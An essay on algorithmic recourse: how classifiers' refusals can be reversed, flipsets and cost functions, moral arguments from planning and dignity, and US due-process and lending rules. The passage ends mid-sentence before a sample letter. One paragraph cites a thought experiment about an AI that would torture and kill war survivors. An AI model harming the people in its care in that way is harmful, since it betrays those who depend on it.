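# Algorithmic recourse: what a person refused by a classifier can do about it, why that matters, and how it differs from fairness

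## What recourse is: the ability to change a refusal

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change a predictive model's unfavourable decision by altering something about their own situation. The usual example is a refused loan, but recourse also applies when a model helps to decide who gets a job interview, a university place, an insurance policy or a public benefit. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, a short workshop paper by Spangher and Ustun (2018), brought the term into machine learning. The technical literature has since grown, and *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods for computing such changes.

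*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner who applies for a personal loan to renovate his house and is refused. He wants to know why he was refused and what he can do to be approved in future, and recourse concerns the second question.

The refusal came from a classifier, a rule that sorts people into two or more classes, here "approve" and "refuse", and is usually learned from past data. Its inputs are features, the recorded facts about a person, such as income, debts or age. Suppose a lender uses only two features, monthly income and monthly spending, and approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least $1,000. Mario earns $3,000 and spends $2,500. His margin is $500, so he receives a negative decision, the classifier's unfavourable outcome. On a graph with income along one axis and spending along the other, the people with a margin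 of exactly $1,000 form a straight line called the decision boundary, where the decision switches. Real credit models use more features, and their boundaries can bend, but a refused person is still on the wrong side of the boundary and must be able to cross it to change the refusal.

### The formal definition

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019), the full version of the workshop paper, defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a "fixed model" by altering features they can change. "Fixed" means that the lender's rule stays the same while the person changes. If a model would approve Mario were he ten years younger, that alone gives him no recourse, because he can't change his age.

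They then write the definition as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the list of the person's features, which for Mario is (3,000, 2,500). An action a is a list of changes with one entry per feature, so (500, 0) means earning $500 more while spending the same. The person's profile after the change is x + a. The classifier f gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Ustun and colleagues deal with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a coefficient, add the results to a constant, and approve when the total is zero or more. Mario's total is 3,000 − 2,500 − 1,000 = −500, so he is $500 short. A(x) is the set of actions open to somebody with features x, and cost(a; x) is a number that stands for the effort of the action. The only requirements are that this number is zero for doing nothing and is never lower for a larger change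 than for a smaller one. The problem is to find the action open to Mario that gets him approved with the least effort.

Writing the new profile as x + a assumes that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this assumption can fail with a loan rule of the same form as Mario's. Under the assumption, a raise of $500 is enough. But if Mario spends 50 cents of every extra dollar, he needs a raise of $1,000, and if he spends every extra dollar, no raise is enough. To avoid this assumption, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, replace x + a with the profile that would result after the action has also affected the person's other features. Working out that profile requires a causal model of how the features depend on each other.

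Another variant requires only that the probability of approval after the action reach a chosen threshold, not that approval be certain. Plečko and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a person who returns for a new decision is not in quite the same state as before. In their example, a student fails an exam, follows the advice to attend office hours, and resits two weeks later with the same ability but different amounts of sleep and stress.

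### Which changes count

Most of the difficulty is in A(x). A feature is actionable if the person can change it in the required direction through their own action. It is immutable if they cannot change it at all, like a birthplace or a past default, so its entry in a must be zero. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot undo it. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features that can change but that the person cannot change directly, such as a credit score, which may rise after a year of regular repayments.

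*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) lists constraints that are easy to state but awkward to compute with. The number of bank accounts must be a whole number. A person who marries is no longer single, so two entries must change together. An applicant who gains two years of account history also gets two years older, which matters if the classifier uses age.

All of this treats actionability as a property of the feature, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that it is often a property of the person. Ustun and colleagues count current debt, having a savings account and having a retirement account as actionable. But an American with a very large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and US bankruptcy law discharges such debt only in very unusual circumstances. An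 undocumented immigrant may not be able to open either account. Features can also be actionable separately but not together. Someone could quit work and borrow to take a master's degree, or work overtime and pay off debts, but telling them to do both is useless. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have panels of stakeholders and outside experts make these judgements instead of the people who write the software.

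In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) build the objection into the formula by giving each person u their own cost function and their own set of feasible actions, a subset of what is open to people in general. They propose asking applicants, before computing any advice, which features they cannot change and how hard they would find it to change the others. In their experiments, the strict limits made recommendations markedly less likely to reverse the decision and led to less realistic profiles. The lower rate of reversal is probably closer to the truth about who has recourse.

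### Flipsets

A solution to the problem gives one action. Ustun and colleagues collect several into what they call a flipset, a list of alternative sets of changes, each of which would reverse ("flip") the decision. Their illustration is a person whom a classifier has refused credit:

| Change | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of credit cards | 5 | 3 |
| Current debt | $3,250 | $1,000 |
| Savings account *and* retirement account | neither | both |

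Making the changes in any one row is enough to reverse the refusal. To build the list, the software solves the problem, records the easiest action, forbids that combination of features, and solves again, until the list has enough rows or no further combination works. Spangher and Ustun explain that a person needs more than one row to choose from because a given row may be out of reach for reasons that only that person knows.

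Flipsets computed from real data are messier. Ustun and colleagues found five options for one applicant in a set of credit card records. Three were to make a most recent payment of $790 instead of nothing, to have four months with a zero balance in the last six instead of one, or to combine a $515 payment with one extra month at zero.

A flipset lists the features to change but not the ones that must stay the same, a limitation its inventors acknowledge. An applicant who gives up two credit cards as recommended, but meanwhile changes an unlisted feature for the worse, may be refused again. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change to leave a margin.

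### When no action works

The person has recourse if the optimisation problem has a solution. If no solution exists, the problem is infeasible, which proves that the person has no recourse, because the constraints cover every action the person can take and none of those actions would change the refusal.

Moving every actionable feature as far as possible in the helpful direction gives the highest score a person can get from a linear classifier. If that score still falls short, no action can change the refusal. For the general problem, Ustun and colleagues use an integer-programming solver, a program that searches over discrete choices and returns either the easiest action that works or a proof that there is none. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

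Kothari and colleagues give a small example in which a lender uses two yes-or-no features: whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Either feature can change from no to yes, but not back. In the data, 42 people have a yes on both, of whom 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. The most accurate classifier refuses all 42 and approves everybody else. Because these 42 people cannot change either feature, no feasible action would reverse their refusal, a situation Kothari and colleagues call preclusion. Choosing the most accurate model therefore precluded the 15 who repaid as well as the 27 who did not.

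A search that finds no action often doesn't prove that none exists. Many methods consider only profiles that occur in the training data, or generate a batch of candidates and discard the impossible ones, so they can miss an action that exists. Others return a change that the person could never make. Kothari and colleagues therefore let a verification method answer "yes" or "no" to whether recourse exists, or explicitly abstain. They judge that the vast majority of existing methods were not designed to justify a "no". Ahmed and colleagues sort methods into six families and say that the constraint-based family guarantees optimal solutions, but its running time can grow exponentially on large datasets or deep models.

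Even a valid proof is only as reliable as the limits set in A(x). Ustun and colleagues show that if features have no bounds, a linear classifier with a single actionable feature gives everyone recourse, since a person's income, for example, can in theory rise forever. A model can then count as providing recourse even when someone earning $50,000 a year would need to earn $1 million. If the bounds are too tight, the analysis can conclude that a person has no recourse when they do. Ustun and colleagues advise keeping the bounds loose and letting absurd demands show up as high costs.

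Kothari and colleagues point out that an audit using only indisputable constraints, such as that people do not get younger, can show that a model leaves some people without recourse but cannot show that everyone has it. A person's private circumstances can only rule out more actions. Someone who has no recourse under the audit's constraints therefore has none in reality, while someone who has recourse under them may still have none in reality.

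### The cost function decides the advice

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano illustrate cost with a university that admits applicants on two features, their score on the SAT (a standardised admission test) and their grade point average, or GPA, which runs from 0 to 4. The classifier admits an applicant if

0.5 · SAT/1500 + 0.5 · GPA/3 ≥ 1.

A student has an SAT score of 1200, which contributes 0.4, and a GPA of 3.0, which contributes 0.5. The total is 0.9, so the student needs another 0.1. Each SAT point adds 1/3000 and each GPA point adds 1/6, so the student can get in by raising the SAT score by 300 points to 1500 or the GPA by 0.6 to 3.6.

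Which route is easier depends on how the two kinds of effort compare. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assume that 0.1 of GPA is as hard to gain as 10 SAT points, so they weight a full GPA point at 100 and an SAT point at 1. The SAT route then takes 300 × 1 = 300 units of effort and the GPA route takes 0.6 × 100 = 60, so improving grades takes one-fifth as much effort. The paper gives 600 for the GPA route and concludes that the student should retake the test, which doesn't follow from its stated weights.

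The slip happens to make the point better than the correct figure would have. A cost of 600 is what the GPA route would come to at a weight of 1,000:

| Weight of one GPA point | Cost of 0.6 GPA | Cost of 300 SAT points | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 300 | GPA |
| 500 | 300 | 300 | tie |
| 1,000 | 600 | 300 | SAT |

The student and the admission rule are the same in every row, so the assumption about effort alone determines what the university would tell the student to do. The tie falls at 500 because one GPA point adds as much to the total as 500 SAT points. A student who finds it easier to gain one GPA point than 500 SAT points should work on grades, and one who finds it harder should retake the test. If the two are equally hard, any mixture will do, such as gaining 150 SAT points and 0.3 GPA points.

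A feature's weight matters for recourse only if the feature is actionable. A student who has already left school can't change their GPA, however heavily the classifier weights it. If that GPA is below 2.8, the student has no recourse, because even the maximum SAT score of 1600 leaves the total under 1.

Nobody knows the true weights, and they differ between people. Some students do well on a one-off test, and others do better over a year of coursework. Ustun and colleagues instead measure how far a change would move the person relative to everybody else. One of their cost functions is the largest shift in percentile rank that the action requires in any feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another, meant for flipsets, uses logarithms to give changes near the top of the range a higher cost. Going from the 90th to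 the 95th percentile of income has more than six times the cost of going from the 50th to the 55th. Both functions treat equal percentile shifts in different features as equally hard unless an expert says otherwise. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that any cost based on the average or typical person favours the majority over minorities and outliers. They recommend personal cost functions or, where these are impractical or intrusive, offering several options. Budde and colleagues personalise the cost of changing each feature by multiplying it by a difficulty weight drawn from the applicant's own answers.

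Much of the literature measures the effort of a change by the distance between the old profile and the new one. Karimi and colleagues point out that distance is usually the same in both directions, but effort is not. For example, saving $500 is harder than spending it.

### Ability, cost, advice

Writers on the subject use "recourse" to mean an ability, a cost or a piece of advice, often without saying which. Ustun and colleagues define it as an ability, which a person either has or lacks. Researchers who measure recourse usually measure its cost, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe as a distance from the decision boundary. One definition in the survey by Karimi and colleagues treats recourse as advice, "an actionable set of changes a person can undertake". Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse is best understood as a recommendation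 problem, like picking a few relevant items for a user from a very long list.

A person can have some of the three without the rest. The student with a GPA of 3.0 can get into the university even if nobody tells them how. The immigrant has a flipset, but it consists of opening two accounts that no bank will open for them. The person who needs to earn $1 million has a finite cost and, on paper, the ability to change the decision. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, count an opportunity as real only if the person has the resources to use it, including money, credentials and contacts. A lender that says its model "offers recourse" may have checked only one of the three.

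Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish between reversing one decision and having the standing power to get decisions reversed, a distinction the formula does not capture. If a branch manager likes Mario and waives the rule, he gets his loan but is no better placed the next time a lender refuses him. Someone with the standing power has a way to reverse harmful decisions across a range of possible situations, and knows it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value this power because long-term plans depend on it. They count appeals against decisions based on wrong data as part of it, whereas the formula covers only changes to the person's own features. Solving the optimisation problem for every profile the lender might refuse, and not only for Mario's, comes closer to the standing power, but it still covers only one lender and one version of its rule.

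## Moral arguments for recourse: planning, trust and dignity

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin their case for this standing power with the fact that people plan far ahead. In their example, someone who wants a holiday in Hawaii needs a second job to pay for the ticket, a certificate to get the job, and a training course to get the certificate. Enrolling makes sense only if the traveller can trust that the course will be enough for the certificate and that inflation won't destroy their savings. They call the capacity to act now for ends that are months or decades away "temporally extended agency".

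### The argument from planning

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People reach distant ends through chains of means, in which each step is worth taking only for the sake of the next.
2. Organisations decide, by algorithm or bureaucratic rule, who gets many of those means, such as loans, professional certificates and visas.
3. A refusal can therefore cost a person far more than the thing refused. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family.
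4. People who can't trust that they would have some way past such a refusal have little reason to start on a long plan.
5. To have that trust, they need a way of reversing refusals that works across the situations they might meet, and they need to know in advance that they have it.

Anyone who lives among such organisations therefore has strong reason to want recourse.

There is some evidence that one decision can affect much of a person's life in this way. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study from New Jersey, where driving licences are often suspended as punishment for things unrelated to road safety. Of the people with suspended licences, 42% reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45% could not find another, and 88% of the ones who did earned less than before. Overall, about 39% of suspended drivers ended up out of work or on lower pay. However, a suspension is not a classifier's refusal,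 and the figures don't show that a way to win the licence back would have saved the jobs.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, but that step supports having some way to carry out a plan, and reversing the refusal is only one way. The person who cannot get the car loan might borrow from a relative, try another bank or find a job on a bus route. With enough alternatives, a final refusal from one lender does the plan little harm. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) makes the related point that if a government required banks to use several different scoring models, a personalised explanation of any one of them would matter less. The planning argument is therefore strongest where many organisations rely on the same score, because a person refused by one can expect to be refused by the others.

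### Recourse as a robust good

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano class recourse as a robust good, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account. A robust good provides some simpler benefit both now and if circumstances changed. Pettit's example is friendship, which provides favour. Unlike a fair-weather friend, a real friend would keep helping even if it became inconvenient. Honesty likewise provides truth-telling even when lying would be to the speaker's advantage.

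In the case of recourse, the simpler benefit is the reversal of a harmful decision. Mario could get his loan by spending $500 less a month, but that is only one reversal. He has recourse as a robust good if he could also have reversed a refusal made for a different reason, or one made by an insurer or an employer, and if he can count on this beforehand. Pettit holds that robust goods bring peace of mind, because people who have them need not fear losing the benefit without warning. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect recourse to bring the same peace of mind, which they contrast with a feeling that the French philosopher Condorcet thought especially crushing for poor people, "the idea of being counted for nothing".

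Pettit writes mainly about the qualities of individual people. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that institutions can supply robust goods too. Their example is a fail-safe nuclear reactor, whose layers of safeguards keep people safe even if a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake.

By this standard, a flipset offers at most one reversal, however many options it lists, and sometimes none. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns what grade average a computer science department requires, spends a year retaking courses to reach it, and then finds that the department has raised the requirement because demand has grown. They propose that a flipset should either be valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date. Anyone who made the listed changes in time would get the favourable decision, even if the rule had become stricter for others. A variant, based on the European legal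 principle of *lex mitior* ("the milder law"), would also let the person benefit if the rule had become more lenient. Only an organisation with power over the decision can give such a guarantee. An independent coach who recommends the same changes can only warn that the rules may change.

A friend's favour is reliable because the friend has a lasting disposition to give it. A list of feature values that would get a loan approved is reliable in this way only if the lender commits to honouring it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the similar point that someone seeking recourse may need to find out which features decided the earlier case and whether that decision is a stable guide for planning.

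Even if a lender kept every promise, its applicants would still lack a standing power to get decisions reversed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine an academic who fails to get any job and asks the interviewing committees what to change. Research universities advise publishing more, in more prestigious venues, while small liberal arts colleges advise publishing nothing further and building up a teaching record. Either might work, but following one rules out the other. People also need this power when they are ill. In another example, an insurer declines to pay for a patient's treatment while the patient is on a morphine drip and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would let relatives or appointed representatives act for people in that position. A better method of computing flipsets would not reconcile the committees' advice or help the patient pursue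 recourse.

The analogy with friendship also implies that recourse is valuable only if the decisions it reverses were worth reversing, since friendship is valuable partly because favour is. If Mario qualifies by making a change that raises his score but leaves him no better able to repay, reversing his refusal may leave him with a debt he can't manage.

### The argument from dignity

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that Pettit's account presupposes consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. They offer a second argument for readers who put human dignity first. Immanuel Kant grounded dignity in humanity, which his interpreters usually take to involve the capacity to choose one's own ends and the capacity for autonomy, or directing one's own life. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that both capacities depend on the long-term planning that recourse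 makes possible.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also draw on later philosophers. James Griffin traces dignity to the capacity to form, revise and pursue a life one considers worthwhile. Joseph Raz holds that respecting dignity entails "treating humans as persons capable of planning and plotting their future". Lon Fuller stresses that people should be able to understand the constraints imposed on them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that one clear way to make a rule understandable is to explain what it would take to get a different result.

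Fuller's premise is a reason to tell people the rule, but understanding a rule doesn't always help a person meet it. Somebody too short for a fairground ride can understand the height limit and still have no way of getting on. Raz's and Griffin's premises support recourse more directly, since planning a future takes more than understanding what stands in the way. One refusal, even a final one, leaves a person's capacity to plan intact, but repeated refusals threaten it when they leave somebody with little to plan for. Dignity, like robustness, is therefore a better argument for the standing power than for any single flipset.

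Kant's emphasis on choosing ends raises a further difficulty. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) calls the recourse literature a major advance, but objects that recourse usually begins once the target, such as credit, admission or employment, has been fixed. A flipset helps Mario get a loan on the lender's terms, but it gives him no part in setting those terms and doesn't help him decide whether he should pursue a loan.

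### Decisions on features that nobody can change

*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) makes a more direct argument, which it credits to the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. If a decision that materially affects people rests on factors they cannot realistically change, such as race or gender, it "eliminates our agency and is therefore unjust".

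This is too strong as a general rule. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a prospective pilot who could meet the eyesight standard only through risky surgery. The standard may be hard on the applicant, but it isn't unjust, because pilots need to see well.

In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue that an organisation may subject people to an algorithmic system only under principles that each of them could reasonably endorse. Whether people could endorse a system depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and whether it burdens some people more than others. Using a feature outside a person's control therefore counts against a system but does not by itself rule it out.

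One of their cases concerns two Tennessee teachers, Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner, who taught physical education and art. The state's evaluation system used pupils' test scores, but those subjects had no tests, so it scored both teachers on the whole school's results. When that score fell, Wagner missed a bonus and Braeuner lost her chance to be considered for tenure, although classroom observers had given both excellent marks.

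Rubel and colleagues also separate responsibility from control. Teachers can bring snacks to every class or repair the air conditioning themselves, and this might raise test scores, but a school should not hold it against them if they don't. A flipset for a low-scoring teacher could recommend both changes, and both would count as actionable, because the formal definition of recourse requires only that a person can make a change. The example shows that it also matters whether anyone can reasonably expect the person to make it.

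In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill rejects reasonable endorsement as an account of what makes actions right. Hill imagines an AI that looks after the survivors of a nuclear war but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. No survivor could reasonably endorse a principle that everybody shared, yet it would still be permissible for one to hug another. Hill still accepts the verdict on the Tennessee system, but argues that it needs no theory of autonomy. Consequentialists will expect bad results from basing high-stakes decisions on unreliable scores, and virtue ethicists will see no virtue in making decisions that way.

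The same kind of agreement can support recourse, but only in some cases. The Tennessee scores were inaccurate and beyond the teachers' control, so there were grounds to object to them under every theory. But when a feature that nobody can change makes predictions more accurate, a consequentialist may well want to keep it.

### The capability approach

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien build on Amartya Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities. Functionings are the things a person is or does, such as being healthy or cycling. Capabilities are the functionings a person has the real freedom to achieve. Someone who could cycle to work but always takes the bus has the capability without the functioning. Getting a decision from a model is a functioning, and recourse is the capability to get it. On this view, a good recommendation is one the applicant could follow, even if they decide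 the loan isn't worth the trouble.

People with equal resources can still have unequal capabilities because they differ in the personal, social and environmental conditions that affect what they can do with those resources. Sen's followers call these conditions conversion factors. A person with depression needs more resources than others to reach the same level of motivation. A woman may rule out further education because her community would frown on it. Under a causal model of their features, both could follow a recommendation to get a degree, but both may lack the real freedom to do so.

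Sullivan and Verreault-Julien assume that recourse is desirable and ask what makes a recommendation good. They don't claim to prove that recourse is the best response to opaque decisions. They argue that people who can get a favorable decision are better off than people who cannot, if capabilities are a key measure of well-being. But they also point out that capabilities compete with each other. Studying for a qualification may get Mario his loan but damage his health, so an extra way to reverse a refusal doesn't always leave a person freer overall.

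This gives them a reason to offer people several options that differ in the time and resources they require. By their count, only 16 of the 60 methods in the survey by Karimi and colleagues include diversity among their constraints. They also warn that a list of options can become too long to use, and leave the right length to user studies.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh starts from institutions that people can't avoid. Her opening example is Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He has no say in the rules, cannot adjust his behaviour to them and cannot contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls the abilities he lacks informed self-advocacy. She groups them under representation (putting one's interests and values to the people who make the rules), agency (working within existing rules to reach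 one's goals) and accountability (getting errors and unfairness corrected).

Recourse in the formal sense falls under agency. Vredenburgh argues that agency also depends on accountability, because people can rationally plan for the long term only if they are reasonably confident that they can get mistakes corrected. Representation includes a say in the terms on which institutions offer their goods, something *The Illusion of Opting* finds missing from recourse.

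In her account, these abilities matter most where an institution is both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, the people at the top can impose rules on others while knowing little about their lives. An institution is non-voluntary if it exercises power that people can't escape, or if it distributes goods so important that people can't reasonably stay away. Josef K. could not opt out of the courts, and few people can do without employers or banks. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people subject to them can conform to the rules and correct mistakes.

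Instead of giving people flipsets, Vredenburgh would have decision-makers explain the general rule and what tends to bring about the desired outcome across the population, such as what tends to make people repay loans. She thinks people need this information for agency. Experts would help individuals apply it to their own cases for free, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. She rejects a requirement to personalise every explanation because it would force decision-makers to collect extensive data about each person. Mario would get less precise advice than "spend $500 less", but it would be more likely to remain useful if the lender changed its model or he applied elsewhere.

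### Knowing that a door is closed

People can also plan around a refusal they can't reverse. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a health insurer that rejects an applicant because of a pre-existing condition. The applicant can't change the condition, but knowing the reason lets them look for other insurance or vote for a different healthcare system. A would-be pilot who learns at sixteen that poor eyesight rules out flying can train for something else.

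*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) takes the opposite view. It is about the groups that algorithms sort people into, and argues that decisions based on things people cannot control damage their autonomy and their ability to plan. More transparency would not fix this, because information about a process that people cannot control "will not help them to achieve their life goals".

Whether the information helps depends on the person's other options. Taylor's applicant gains something if another insurer ignores the condition. If every insurer treats it the same way, the applicant is left only with the vote, which won't pay this year's medical bills. The planning argument therefore supports two different demands. Clear and predictable rules help people avoid pursuing options that are closed to them, even when the rules depend on features they can't change. Recourse becomes important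 when the closed option is the only way to get something they need.

Rubel and colleagues give a reason, unrelated to planning, for wanting to know how a decision was made. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son Mikhail to move into her apartment so that she could care for him. The manager turned him down because a tenant-screening program had reported a disqualifying criminal record, with no details. Mikhail had no convictions. Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo had a claim to know how the decision was made even if knowing could no longer change it, because people need to be able to interpret what happens to them.

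It is less clear what to tell someone who could get a different decision only by making very hard changes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would set a limit on difficulty. If even the easiest set of changes exceeded it, the person would still see those changes, with a warning that they are probably too onerous to pursue. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien urge caution about such limits, since the system seldom knows enough about people to judge what is too hard for them, and people who hear that something is beyond them may come to believe it. Because the warning leaves the details in view, the two positions differ mainly over how to describe the option. A system that hid hard options would be more worrying on either view.

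### Which decisions, and at what cost

None of these writers claims that everyone should have recourse against every classifier. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano write about high-stakes decisions, and Gupta and colleagues state that recourse need not apply universally. Ustun and colleagues say people should have recourse in lending, hiring and the allocation of social services. They add that the concept is useful even where there is no universal right to recourse. For example, they think a defendant whom a model classes as likely to reoffend should be able to change the prediction by altering specific features.

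Vredenburgh proposes that the right to an explanation depends on the stakes and on what the institution distributes. When the stakes are low, nobody has this right. When they are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, it may not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to conform to it. She counts credit as an entitlement. If the institution instead distributes high-stakes benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, applicants need only be equally well placed to understand the criteria.

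Competition limits recourse even more than it limits explanation. Suppose a department has 100 places and turns away 50 of its 150 applicants. Each of the 50 could have got in by raising their grades, so each receives a correct flipset. If all 50 follow the advice, there are still only 100 places, so either the threshold rises or some people who were first admitted lose out. Not everyone can have the standing power to reverse a refusal when the good is scarce. Loans are different, because a bank can often lend to more people if more of them become able to repay. For scarce goods, Vredenburgh suggests that it is sometimes better to create more pathways to the good, so that less depends on knowing how to compete for it.

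Showing that recourse is valuable also doesn't show that people have a right to it. Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too great a burden. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions. Taylor doubts it, because some systems may be impossible to explain and a general duty to explain would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and governments than anyone has asked of them before. Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get the benefits people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support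 a right.

These objections don't carry over directly to recourse, because a lender could guarantee approval to anyone who makes certain changes without explaining how its model works. But guaranteeing recourse can mean accepting more defaults. In Kothari and colleagues' two-feature example, a group of 42 people includes 15 who repay and 27 who default, and the lender can spare the 15 a refusal they can't reverse only by lending to the whole group. The arguments from planning and dignity give those 15 grounds to complain even if the model is accurate. But the arguments don't settle how many defaults a lender should accept to avoid such refusals. They also can't establish how often real models force that choice, whether people who follow a flipset are then approved, or whether applicants would plan differently if they had one.

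## Due process and the law: what a refused person is owed

Lawyers have worked much longer than computer scientists on what an authority owes the people it turns down. The American constitutional term is due process, which in most settings means notice of the decision, the reasons for it, and a chance to be heard by somebody who can change it.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City cut off welfare payments. Recipients could object in writing beforehand, but the city offered a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The Court held that a hearing had to come before the cutoff, because someone who turns out to be eligible may have nothing to live on in the meantime. The city had to let recipients speak in person, present evidence and question the witnesses against them. The official deciding the case had to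 be impartial and give reasons for the decision.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set limits. The Social Security Administration stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed and laid down the test that US courts still use. They weigh

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk;
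- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative effort.

Eldridge's benefits did not depend on financial need, and doctors' written reports were less prone to error than witness testimony. He could also get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

In this test, a mistake means applying the existing rule incorrectly. Suppose Mario's lender were a public agency that had recorded his monthly spending as $2,500 when he really spends $1,900. His true margin is $1,100, above the required $1,000, so he already qualifies, and a hearing could correct the record. Advice to spend $500 less would address a problem he doesn't have. If the $2,500 is correct, even a perfect hearing would end in the same refusal, and he needs to know how to reach the required margin.

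Recourse serves the part of due process that concerns notice. US courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for people to tell what they forbid, on the ground that people need to know a rule before they can adjust to it. A flipset, which lists changes that would reverse a refusal, can give an applicant that kind of knowledge about a classifier. But it doesn't give them an official to talk to, a way to dispute the record or an independent check on whether the lender followed its own rule.

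The constitutional right also binds only governments, not private lenders, employers or landlords, and it protects benefits that people already receive more firmly than ones they are applying for. When a private bank refuses Mario, he has only the rights that statutes give him.

### Due process when software decides

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron described how automation can undermine these protections even when nobody repeals them. One of her main examples was Colorado's public benefits system, which contained more than 900 incorrect rules written by programmers and produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. No legislature or agency had adopted those rules as policy. A recipient at a hearing could hardly object to a rule that nobody knew existed, and hearing officers tend to trust the computer. Citron proposed that agencies test their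 software, record the rules behind each decision, and make hearing officers explain how far they relied on the system.

Recourse would have served the people in Colorado badly, because a flipset computed from the faulty system would have listed ways to meet conditions that the law did not impose. The *Mathews* test can undervalue safeguards if a court considers only one claimant. Checking the code is expensive relative to one person's benefits, but an error affects everybody in the same position.

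Citron and Frank Pasquale extended the argument to private scoring in *The Scored Society* (2014). They wanted regulators to test scoring systems and people to be able to inspect and correct their own data. They also proposed interactive models that would show people how a hypothetical change would affect their score. In their example, somebody with an overdue bill can take out an expensive payday loan now or earn the money through overtime and pay late, and the better choice depends on how much paying late would lower their score. This part of the proposal is close to recourse, and it would help people before they were refused.

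Courts have ruled differently on the government's use of secret scores. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided it came with written warnings, even though the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not examine how the company computed it. A year later a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district because they had no way to verify scores that could get them fired. Neither case addressed telling people how to improve their scores.

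### What a US lender must tell an applicant

Two federal statutes apply when a private lender refuses an applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives applicants access to the data that credit bureaus hold about them.

A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

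The lender must disclose the "principal reasons", meaning the factors that contributed most to the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, lets lenders choose how to identify these factors, but its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

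This method can leave out the easiest way to be approved. Suppose the people who just passed Mario's lender's rule earn $4,200 a month on average and spend $3,200:

| Factor | Just approved, on average | Mario | Mario's points compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,200 | $3,000 | 1,200 lower |
| Spending | $3,200 | $2,500 | 700 higher |
| Margin | $1,000 | $500 | 500 lower |

Income is the only factor on which he did worse, so the letter would give insufficient income as the reason. He could also qualify by spending $500 less, but the letter would not have to mention spending. The reason given is accurate, but it is based on how he compares with other people, not on what he could change.

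The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters. The one for lenders that use a scoring system comes, in condensed form, to this:

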